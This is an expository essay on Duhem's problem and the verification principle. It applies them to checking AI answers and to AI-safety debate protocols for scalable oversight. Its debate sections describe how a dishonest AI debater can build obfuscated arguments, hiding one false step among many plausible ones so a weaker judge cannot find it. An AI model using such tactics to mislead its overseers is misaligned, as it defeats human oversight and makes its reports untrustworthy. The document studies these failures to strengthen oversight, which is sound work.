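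Clark Glymour observed that scientists often take an experiment to test some hypotheses in a theory and not others. In the approach he called bootstrapping, they use one part of a theory to test another. Similarly, a driver can check a car's speedometer by dividing the distance on the odometer by the time on the clock. If the result disagrees with the speedometer, any of the three instruments may be wrong. But the driver can check the odometer against mileposts and the clock against a time signal, and if both are right, the speedometer is wrong. Each test relies on some assumption, but not always the same one, so several tests together can locate a fault that no single test could.

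Elliott Sober gives the example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test. She has to assume that the test is reliable to draw any conclusion from it, but the result gives her no reason to change her mind about its reliability. Measuring that takes a different experiment, on people already known to be pregnant or not. Sober concludes that a hypothesis under test has a different standing from the assumptions used to test it. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that holism is a thesis about logic alone, which permits the woman to revise her opinion of the test even if doing so would be unreasonable. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) makes the same distinction between what logic permits and what is reasonable. The purely logical problem gives no reason to suspect one assumption more than another, but working scientists usually have further information that does, and they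 solve the problem in that form every day.

A supervisor is nearly always in the situation that Sober describes. The supervisor estimates an AI judge's error rate from earlier trials on claims with known answers, and a single surprising verdict should hardly change that estimate. Without such trials, the judge's verdict and the sub-claim are both in doubt, and a disagreement between them reveals little about either.

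Quine accepted in 1951 that some statements are closer to experience than others. If we saw something unexpected on Elm Street, for example, we would naturally revise our opinion about whether there are brick houses there rather than our physics. He later regretted having stated holism in a "needlessly strong" way, and wrote that modest chunks of theory are enough to imply an observation. Most commentators regard this as a retreat. Verhaegh thinks Quine still considered the strong version true, because one can always change one's logic or language, but came to see it as a legalism that he did not need for anything he wanted to prove.

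Joe Morrison, in *Evidential Holism*, separates six theses that go by the same name. The mildest is that statements imply observations only in groups, which even critics such as Sober accept. A much bolder one is that experience could lead us to revise any belief. Morrison agrees with Grünbaum that the bolder thesis does not follow from the mildest, or even from the claim that any member of a refuted group may be the false one. He thinks research on evidential holism is largely in decline. The specialists who examined its theses closely found very few of them defensible, while philosophers in other fields kept using the slogans.

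### Sharing out the blame

Even if evidence can test claims only as a group, it need not affect every claim in the group equally. Several authors, including Jon Dorling in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), use probability to calculate how much credibility each claim should lose.

The orbit of Uranus is an example. The hypothesis is Newton's theory, and the auxiliary assumption is that no unknown planet is disturbing Uranus. Suppose their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 (invented numbers), and that the two are independent before the observation. If both are true, Uranus cannot follow the path that astronomers saw. If Newton's theory is true but there is an unknown planet, that exact path is possible but unlikely, because the planet could be in many places. If Newton's theory is false, the path is even less likely, because no rival theory predicts it.

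| Newton's theory | No unknown planet | Probability before | Probability of the observed path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. Bayes's theorem gives each row a new probability equal to its product divided by that total. Newton's theory is true in the first two rows, so its probability is now 0.0072 ÷ 0.0082, or 0.878. The auxiliary assumption that there is no unknown planet is true in the first and third rows, so its probability is now 0.0006 ÷ 0.0082, or 0.073. The failed prediction has lowered the theory's probability only slightly but has made the assumption very unlikely.

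Adams and Le Verrier blamed the auxiliary assumption. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted place.

Le Verrier tried the same remedy for Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He proposed a planet near the sun, which he called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave an extra turning of 42.89 seconds of arc per century, close to the astronomer Simon Newcomb's measurement of 41.24, which had a margin of error of about two. The table can represent such a rival with one change to the third row. If the main alternative to Newton's theory makes the observation quite likely, say 0.5, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 0.19 and that of the auxiliary assumption rises to 0.80. Before anyone had thought of the rival, the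 same observation would have counted mainly against the auxiliary assumption.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. With the original table, an astronomer who began with 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the absence of a planet would end with 0.23 and 0.69. Deborah Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that reconstructing a dispute in this way does not solve it. In her view, scientists find out what to blame by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main hypothesis, with methods designed to reveal particular kinds of error. The history of Uranus supports her, since the telescope ended the uncertainty. But an observer can use the calculation to decide which assumption to test first, and a supervisor with a limited budget has to make the same decision.

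Methods that multiply the probabilities of leaves can go wrong here. The theory and the auxiliary assumption were independent before the observation but not after it, because the observation ruled out both being true. Multiplying 0.878 by 0.073 would still give a 6% chance that both are true.

### The watchmaker's claims and the doctor's

How much of this affects the checking of an AI answer depends on what the answer is about.

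When checking a date or a quotation, a checker can examine each possible source of error separately, as a watchmaker examines the parts of a watch. Suppose an AI system writes that Isaac Newton was born on 4 January 1643, and a reference book gives 25 December 1642. The system or the book may be wrong, or they may be using different calendars. The checker can look into each possibility and will soon find that England still used the Julian calendar, so both dates are right. For a quotation, the checker can compare editions and translations. The main danger is treating two sources as independent when one has copied the other.

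A function in a computer program is even more like a wheel in a watch. A programmer can take it out, feed it chosen inputs and replace the database it normally uses with a simple stand-in. If a test fails, the fault may be in the function, the expected answer or the stand-in, and the programmer can inspect all three. Some claims about software are more like the doctor's. A program may freeze once a week when many people are using it, even though each function passes its own tests. Still, an engineer can rerun the program with one component switched off, while a doctor can't switch off a patient's liver to test it.

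Whether a checker can test a causal claim on its own depends on the evidence available. The answer about the knee left out that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. One patient whose blood began to clot more slowly after a week of paracetamol would be weak evidence for this, since a new antibiotic, a change of diet or a double dose of warfarin could also have caused the change. A checker with only that case is in the same position as Duhem's doctor. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients on warfarin by lot to paracetamol or a dummy pill. Other causes then differ between the groups only by chance, so researchers don't have to rule them out one at a time. The remaining assumptions, such as that the patients took their pills and that the laboratory measured clotting correctly, can be checked separately. A checker of AI answers can rarely run a trial, but can find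 out whether someone else has.

A checker cannot test a new scientific theory just by judging its parts separately. Uranus and Mercury both departed from the orbits predicted using Newton's theory, but a new planet explained the first discrepancy and a new theory of gravity explained the second. If a supervisor split Newton's theory into its laws and gave each to a separate judge, the verdict on the first law would be useless, because a judge could reconcile that law with any motion. Splitting can still help to check whether the prediction follows from the theory and its auxiliary assumptions. That is a question of mathematics, so a judge or a proof checker can go through the derivation step by step. But when the derivation is sound and the prediction fails, somebody has to consider the theory and the assumptions together.

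Recursive debate works best on claims whose parts can be tested separately. For example, an opponent who disputes a count of primes can count each half of the range separately. In an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate, the debaters can't settle the dispute by testing each part on its own.

### When each part has its own evidence

The study of Twitter rumours by Akhter and colleagues comes close to an experiment on this difference. A language model, Qwen3-14B, judged each rumour using either the same news articles repeated for every sub-claim or only the sentences that annotators had matched to each sub-claim. The researchers also varied whether the model was given the correct verdict on each sub-claim, no verdicts, or verdicts predicted in another step, which were often wrong. When the rumours were not split into sub-claims, the model's F1 score, averaged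 over true and false rumours, was 56.4.

| Verdicts on the sub-claims | Same evidence for all | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| None | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 43.4 | 59.6 |
| Predicted by a smaller network trained for the task | 44.2 | 58.4 |

Splitting clearly helped only in the top right-hand cell. The gain in the cell beside it could be chance. Matched evidence without verdicts was slightly worse than no splitting, so sorting the evidence is not enough without judging the parts. Unreliable verdicts did the most damage when the evidence was unsorted, lowering the score by about 12 points compared with leaving the rumour whole. They did little harm with matched evidence, perhaps because the model could detect when a verdict did not fit the sentences next to it. The results in the rows with predicted verdicts come from a small test set and varied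 a lot between runs, so differences of a few points there mean little.

Two other collections, of 1,181 and 163 complex claims, had no matched evidence. With the same evidence repeated and no verdicts, splitting the claims lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on the larger collection. On the smaller one, the score fell from 73.7 to 72.5, which could be chance.

Akhter and colleagues also recommend judges that abstain when unsure. The smaller network abstained on 35% of the sub-claims and Qwen on 16%. The two were right about equally often when they ruled on sub-claims that the evidence settled. But the network, which abstained more, recognised only 4% of the false sub-claims, against Qwen's 31%, and the last two rows of the table are nearly the same. The case for abstaining is therefore weaker than Akhter and colleagues suggest.

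The favourable result also took a lot of human work. The annotators chose the sentences that justified their own verdicts, so they had already done most of the checking by the time the evidence matched the sub-claims. An automatic system has to find those sentences itself, and its verdict then depends on a further auxiliary assumption, that the sentences it found are the ones that bear on the claim.

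That assumption is often false, even when the final verdict is right. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) describes a system that correctly reported the evidence supported a claim, but cited a passage that gave a different date. The paper measures how often this happens by having a separate model check whether the cited passage implies the claim. On one set of claims with evidence from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67% of the time without any splitting. But when it said the evidence supported a claim, the passage it cited did so only 30% of the time. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because on other data the checking model rejected about a fifth of the passages that human labels counted as supporting the claim.

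Splitting the claims made the citations better and the verdicts worse. Dey and Collomosse used six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and looked for evidence for each slot that a claim filled. Llama's cited passages then supported the claim in 73% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 51%. The largest losses of accuracy were on FEVER, a standard collection of short claims about facts in Wikipedia:

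| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Fixed slots | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| Fixed slots, then a check against the whole claim | 84.5% | 78.7% |
| Atomic sub-claims | 87.2% | 93.3% |

The repair in the third row supplements the slot-based verdict by checking whether any passage supports or contradicts the full claim. In the ten combinations of model and data where the slots had lowered accuracy, this recovered 53% of the loss. Atomic sub-claims, which leave a simple claim almost whole, avoided most of the loss in accuracy on FEVER. Across all four collections, they did better than leaving claims unsplit in four of eight comparisons, so they are not a general remedy either. All of these models are small, and a stronger one might need less help matching evidence to the parts of a claim.

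One of the errors that Dey and Collomosse classify is one a holist would expect, in which each part of a claim passes its own test but the whole claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a mayor resigned in May after a flood. One article reports that the mayor resigned and another describes a flood in May, so each slot has evidence, but the flood was in a different year. Adding a program that compared the slots with passages from the original documents made such errors less common, but it could not recover passages that the first step had failed to pick out.

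## Finding the error in a long argument

A judge who can test each step of an argument separately may still not know which step to test. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with people in place of AI systems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no remedy for it.

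### Debates about physics

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, had earlier looked for rules that would let people get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. In their experiments, two debaters argued before a judge who knew little physics, one for the right answer to a physics problem and the other for a wrong one. The first judges, hired online, often paid too little attention. Later judges had to get five out of five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Another person, who did not see the debate, explained what the wording of the problem meant.

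The researchers changed the rules repeatedly because dishonest debaters kept getting round them. Some debaters gave evasive answers, so both sides had to list explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others used an ambiguous word and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the opponent was allowed to question one of that debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that word. If a debater's claims were all true but misleading together, the opponent could treat the composition step as one more claim and dispute whether the others supported the answer.

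None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. In the simplest recipe, a debater who has to defend a false claim F picks another claim A that has about an even chance of being true, and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false claim F with two claims, A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false (reading "if" as a truth-function). If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater can then defend each of the two in a similar way, using new claims, so that exactly one of the resulting four is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false, and every split is logically valid.

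In the physics debates, the extra claims also had to sound like ones an honest debater would make. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Their examples concerned an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to look at every claim.

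The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but had learned this without going through the opponent's steps. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has none, by claiming that there is no factor below some number X and no factor above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which one was false, however many times the dishonest debater divided the range, could factor the number.

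They considered this example too simple to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on all their parts. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. An expert may also know the answer from having seen many similar problems, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

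### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an AI system argues in 100 steps that a bridge design is safe, and the conclusion depends on every step. An engineer who has seen many designs fail knows that this one will too. Exactly one step is false, but all 100 look equally plausible, so the engineer can only say that each has a 99% chance of being true.

If each stage of the debate cuts the disputed part of the argument in half, the engineer has to guess each time which half to dispute, and has about a 1% chance of ending at the false step. In the debate about counting primes, the opponent always knew which half to dispute.

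A judge who checks steps at random does not learn much either. The judge has to distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same length, whose dishonest critic also says that there is an error somewhere. If the judge starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and finds nothing wrong, the figures are:

| Steps checked | Chance of finding no error if one step is false | Judge's probability that the argument is sound |
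|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 90.9% |
| 95 | 5% | 95.2% |

Debaters who are allowed to state probabilities can also gain by exaggerating them. If a debater says that a step is 99.99% likely to be true when the honest estimate is 98%, the step will still turn out true 98 times in 100, and each time the exaggerated figure will look better. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes heavily, so that honest estimates score better on average. But the judge then has to be as precise as the debaters. In one honest argument, the largest disagreement over any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

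Like Duhem's physicist after a failed prediction, the engineer knows that the whole is wrong but not which part. Probabilities do not help locate the error, because every step starts equally plausible and ends with the same 1% share of the blame. But the physicist could not test one hypothesis without relying on others, whereas a judge could examine each written step of this argument by itself. Checking all 100 steps would find the error, but the amount of checking becomes a serious obstacle when an argument has billions of steps, or so many that nobody could write them all down.

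Iterated amplification has the same weakness. If the person splitting up a question includes a subquestion the model cannot answer, the final answer may be wrong, and nobody can distinguish a bad split from a good one without working through every part of it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions for relying on debate in training.

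### Writing out the whole argument

If an argument is short enough to write out, an AI opponent can read all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues based doubly-efficient debate on this in 2023. One debater writes down every step in a form that a person could judge, the other identifies a step as wrong, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, however much the dishonest side uses. A longer argument does not require the judge to answer more questions.

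In a debate, a judge could check a long legal contract by ruling on one disputed passage. When a step is a matter of opinion, the debaters predict what people will say. Suppose a debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study as badly designed. The debater has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. In this version, the number of human judgements depends on how much small changes in such probabilities affect the final answer.

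The main obstacle is finding the error, not the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a judge can settle a debate about a computation with s simple logical operations by reading log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits that identify the disputed operation, one bit for its claimed result and two for its inputs. But this calculation assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always name the faulty operation.

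A real opponent has to find the false step, and a small rate of false alarms makes that harder. Suppose a model checks each step of the bridge argument and is right 99% of the time, whether the step is true or false. It will probably flag the false step, but on average it will also flag about one of the 99 true ones. In an argument of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 100 true ones. Checking the flagged steps again would help only if the second check did not repeat the mistakes of the first.

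Requiring arguments to be written out in full also excludes many of them. To defend a large software change this way, a programmer would have to document how and why every part works and answer each plausible criticism in advance. An AI system may also reach a conclusion by a short route of its own, when the version people could follow is too long for anyone to produce.

### One side splits, the other estimates

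In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) wanted to let debaters examine one branch of an argument without writing out the rest. In their protocol, the honest side does not have to locate the error. A prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator estimates the probability of each. The prover then has to show where the estimator is wrong.

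1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the prover's claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim. The prover gains if it differs from the earlier one in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the other.
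4. The prover picks a sub-claim, and the second and third moves are repeated for it, with higher stakes.
5. At the last level, a person judges the chosen sub-claim. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the predicted direction.

The prover also receives a small opening reward, which increases the more the estimator agrees with the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

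Suppose the prover claims, correctly, that regular paracetamol strengthens warfarin's effect. The evidence is nine trials, all of them sound, and the claim holds as long as at least five are. Let the stakes be ¼ for the opening, ½ for comparing the two estimates and 1 for the human verdict on a trial. The prover's average reward depends on what the estimator does:

| Estimator | Opening | Comparison | Human verdict | Total |
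|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the claim 40% but tells the truth about the trials | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gives the claim 40% and each trial 67% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

An estimator that denies the true claim must later contradict either itself or the person at the end. Because the stakes rise, it loses more from either contradiction than it gained from the lie. The estimator therefore does best by telling the truth, and an honest prover can count on at least 0.25.

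Now suppose the prover defends the bridge. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false, so it gives it 0% and each step 99%, adding that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. If the prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Since 99 steps in 100 are true, the average gain is zero, and the estimator defeats the argument without finding the error.

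The general results have the same form. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and ρ the factor by which errors can grow from the sub-claims to the claim they support. Let P be the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. Then:

- Completeness: on questions where the prover can answer every sub-claim and errors grow by no more than ρ, an honest prover gets an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
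- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that holds the average reward to at most P ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a small amount that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. In the warfarin example d is 1 and ρ is 2, which gives the 0.25 in the table. The computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in one split, so the prover would have to divide the 100 steps in stages.

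Soundness is a claim about average rewards, and so about what training will encourage. It does not guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists for any given prover. It constructs one by repeatedly comparing estimates with the truth, which nobody knows in the cases where debate is needed. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar estimator.

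### The error in the first version

In the 2025 version, the estimator assigned probabilities to the sub-claims one at a time. After each estimate, a computer randomly labeled the sub-claim "true" with that probability and "false" otherwise, and the next estimate was conditional on the labels so far. If the prover then picked a sub-claim, the next round tested its conditional probability as if it were unconditional.

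This can penalize an estimator whose probabilities are correct. Suppose exactly one of two sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the first a 50% chance of being true. If the computer draws "true" for it, the estimator correctly gives the second 0%, since one of the two must be false. But the draw was random, so the second sub-claim still has a 50% chance of being true, and a prover who says that 0% is too low will gain 0.5 on average. If the computer draws "false", the estimator has to give the second sub-claim 100%, and the prover gains just as much by saying that is too high.

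The July 2026 revision uses marginal probabilities, which assume nothing about the other sub-claims. The marginal probability of the second sub-claim is 50% whatever the computer draws, and the prover gains nothing by disputing it. The estimator must still specify how the sub-claims depend on each other, because two probabilities of 50% alone would not show that the conclusion is certainly false.

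The revision also changes how it measures stability, the condition that small changes in the probabilities of sub-claims must not overturn the conclusion. The first version required small errors in the sub-claims to produce an even smaller error in the claim. This is too strict for marginal probabilities. An estimator could give each of the nine trials a 1% chance of being unsound, with all of them unsound if one is. The claim then also has a 1% chance of failing, however many trials there are. The revision therefore measures how fast errors can grow.

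### True arguments that the protocol rejects

The growth factor ρ depends on how the claim uses its sub-claims. For nine true sub-claims, it has these values:

| The claim holds if | Growth in error at each split | Growth over three splits |
|---|---|---|
| any one sub-claim is true | 1 | 1 |
| at least five are true | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| all nine are true | 9 | 729 |

In the middle row, an estimator that doubts each sub-claim by 1% can doubt the claim by at most 1.8%, because five sub-claims have to fail together for the claim to fail. The last row is Adams's bound, the sum of all the parts' uncertainties. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly like the last column.

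Suppose the bridge argument is now sound, and its 100 steps are all true and necessary. A dishonest estimator can still give the same estimates as before, 0% for the conclusion and 99% for each step. With the stakes from the warfarin example, the honest prover loses the opening reward, gains nothing from the comparison, and gains 0.01 when a person confirms a step. The prover of the false argument got zero. Because the two results are nearly indistinguishable, a supervisor who relies on the protocol has to reject both arguments.

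Raising the stakes a hundredfold in each round would restore the guarantee, but the reward an honest prover could count on would be only 0.0001. The estimator would need far more computation to keep a dishonest prover's reward well below that.

Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. Soundness holds for unstable arguments too, so a false one earns the prover almost no reward. But the protocol also rejects some true conclusions, including ones that both AI systems know to be true. These are mainly the conclusions of long arguments in which every step is essential, such as most mathematical proofs. The protocol also gives no guarantee to a prover that cannot answer some of the sub-claims in its own argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts and using their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect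 evidence. In medicine, for example, researchers often leave out one study at a time to check whether the conclusion still holds.

A prover can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by backing each step with several pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. This works if the pieces are independent, but the protocol does not check that they are. If nine trials all used the same faulty test for clotting, they would look like nine pieces of evidence but should count as one. This would affect safety because a false conclusion could pass as well supported.

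Later proposals also depend on stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, which covers the worst case as well as the average. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol applies to exactly the same class of stable problems.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, have a judge question a single AI system and spot-check its answers, because they doubt that two systems will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. The method works for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. If a false result requires at least 10% of the answers to be wrong, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. The full protocol needs further steps to stop the system from changing its answers during questioning.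 They also cite a proof that no such method can work efficiently for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, as in the bridge argument, the judge would have to check them all.

### What experiments have found

People can miss a wrong step in a long written proof for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in 1890. Mathematicians had less reason to search for an error than an honest debater has, because they had no reason to suspect the conclusion, which later turned out to be true. But the physics debates suggest that knowing there is an error does not always help people find it, though Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their examples.

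Most experiments with debate instead measure how often the judge ends up with the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so it does not credit the debate with knowledge they already had. People improved their answers, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, two AI judges started with similar accuracy, but GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% correct to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

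If a judge does better after a debate, the exchange between the debaters may not be the cause, since the judge might have learned as much from reading two separate essays. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that controls for this. A weaker judge decides difficult questions under one of three conditions: alone, after reading two experts' independent arguments, or after the experts have interacted for up to five turns. The difference in results between the last two conditions measures what the interaction adds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a 2024 experiment on mathematics, coding, logic and problems involving images found smaller gains for debate over consultancy, in which a single AI system advises the judge.

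It also notes that researchers often study cases where the judge lacks decisive evidence, such as a passage that only the debaters have read. A debater can settle such a case by quoting the right sentence. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows what to quote, so success in these experiments is weak evidence that debate would work there.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate from start to finish. The prover and the estimator both started as a Llama model with one billion parameters and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger AI models replaced the human judge. Neither side learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

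Guan and Hou believe that the failure is structural, because a good strategy can exist even if ordinary training cannot find it. The soundness proof leaves that possibility open, but their evidence cannot distinguish it from the weakness of the models. In a debate they print, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it was given the passage. All three models are very small by current standards, and a prover that cannot write a relevant sub-claim never reaches the situation the theory describes.

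They do not regard their results as a refutation of the theory, and they did not test obfuscation. The debates were shallow and contained no planted flaws for the estimator to handle. They propose testing obfuscation once training is stable, using deep arguments with hidden errors and some branches that take much more work to check than others. They would measure how often the hidden errors are found as well as how often the final answer is right.

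## Whether every claim can be verified, and what the last checks rest on

However an answer is split, a judge eventually has to rule on some claims directly, and for some of those the judge has no evidence to examine. The logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s took the extreme view that a sentence has no factual meaning if no experience could ever support or undermine it. This thesis, the verification principle, exempts analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean. According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, Friedrich Waismann first stated the principle explicitly in 1930, and Schlick, Carnap and Otto Neurath were among those who took it up.

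A. J. Ayer made the verification principle famous in English with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He wanted to show that metaphysics is nonsense, rather than merely false or unproven. He took his example from Bradley, the idealist whom Russell had opposed: "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not think of any observation that would help to decide whether this was true. The principle did not require that anyone had already made the relevant observations. No rocket of the time could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew what a traveller there would look for, so he counted "there are mountains on the far side of the moon" as meaningful.

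### Proof and refutation by observation

In its strong form, the principle requires that some set of observations could settle the matter conclusively. The lecture notes in University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011) go through three versions, each of which excludes sentences that everyone understands:

| Observations must be able to | Sentence that fails the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
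| prove the sentence | "Arsenic is poisonous" | No finite number of poisonings covers every case |
| refute the sentence | "There is at least one red swan" | Nobody can rule out a red swan that no one has seen |
| prove it or refute it | "Every liquid has a boiling point" | Proof would take every liquid, and refutation would take one liquid at every temperature |

The first row was enough for Ayer to stop requiring conclusive proof, because scientific laws were his model of meaningful speech. He did not think observations could conclusively refute a law either, because, as Duhem argued, a prediction always needs assumptions besides the law. Claims about electrons fail all three tests, because nobody can deduce them, or their denials, from statements about what people see.

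Ayer therefore required only that some possible observation be relevant to whether a sentence is true. To define "relevant" precisely, he called a sentence S factual if some observation statement O follows from S together with other premises, but does not follow from those premises alone. "Every liquid has a boiling point" now passes, because "this has a boiling point" follows from it together with "this is a liquid", but does not follow from "this is a liquid" alone.

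But Ayer had put no limit on the other premises, as Isaiah Berlin pointed out in 1938. The sentence "the Absolute is lazy" passes with the help of one invented for the purpose:

1. The Absolute is lazy.
2. If the Absolute is lazy, this is red.
3. So this is red.

The conclusion is an observation statement, and it does not follow from the second line alone. The same argument works for any statement S, with "if S then O" as the extra premise. Ayer conceded this in 1946.

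*Relevance and Verification* (Blumson, 2020) sets out how David Lewis later closed a small gap in the argument. The trick fails if "if S then O" entails O without S, and one might hope to identify nonsense by this failure. Suppose the trick fails in this way for every observation statement O. In classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so "not S" entails "if S then O", and therefore entails every O, including "it is light" and "it is dark", which contradict each other. So "not S" is a contradiction and S is a tautology. Every sentence therefore counts as either factual or a tautology, and none counts as nonsense.

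Blumson thinks that Ayer could avoid the problem by changing the logic. In relevant logic, a conditional is not true merely because its first half is false, so the argument about "not S" fails and the criterion may exclude something after all. This is a weak defence of Ayer's project, because Blumson concedes that the trick with the Absolute still works in many relevant logics.

### Church's proof

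In the second edition of his book, Ayer restricted the extra premises by defining two kinds of verifiability:

- A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails another that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it entails an observation statement that they do not entail alone, and each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or already known to be indirectly verifiable.

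A sentence has factual meaning if it is verifiable in either way. The premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red" is no longer allowed, because it is neither analytic nor known to be verifiable. Three years later, the logician Alonzo Church showed in a two-page review, *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (1949), that the new criterion fails too.

Church needed three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let p be "the lamp is lit", q "the kettle is on" and r "the window is open". Let s be any sentence whatever, such as "the Absolute is lazy". He combined them into one statement:

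X = (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬s)

In words, either the lamp is off and the kettle is on, or the window is open and the Absolute is not lazy. The proof then runs:

1. Add p to X. If the lamp is lit, the left half of X is false, so the right half must be true, and the window is open. X and p together entail r.
2. p alone does not entail r. So X is directly verifiable, even though it contains s.
3. Now add s to X instead. If the Absolute is lazy, the right half is false, so the left half must be true, and the kettle is on. X and s together entail q.
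4. If X alone does not entail q, then s has made the difference. Its only partner was X, which is directly verifiable, so s is indirectly verifiable.
5. If X alone does entail q, each half of X must entail q. So r and ¬s together entail q. Since r alone does not, ¬s is directly verifiable.

One of the last two steps must apply, so either s or its negation has factual meaning. In the example, step 4 applies, because "the window is open" and "the Absolute is not lazy" do not together settle whether the kettle is on. Either outcome contradicts Ayer's view that "the Absolute is lazy" and "the Absolute is not lazy" are equally meaningless.

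### A principle or a proposal

Another objection is that the verification principle may fail its own test. No observation seems to bear on it, and it is not obviously true by definition. If it is neither verifiable nor analytic, it has no factual meaning by its own standard.

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a model playing an empiricist argued that the verification principle is an analytic rule and so exempt from its own test. The verdict went to its opponent, which scored 0.9 for logic to the empiricist's 0.3. The empiricist's reply is weak as it stands, because a metaphysician can ask why anyone should accept the principle's definition of "meaningful".

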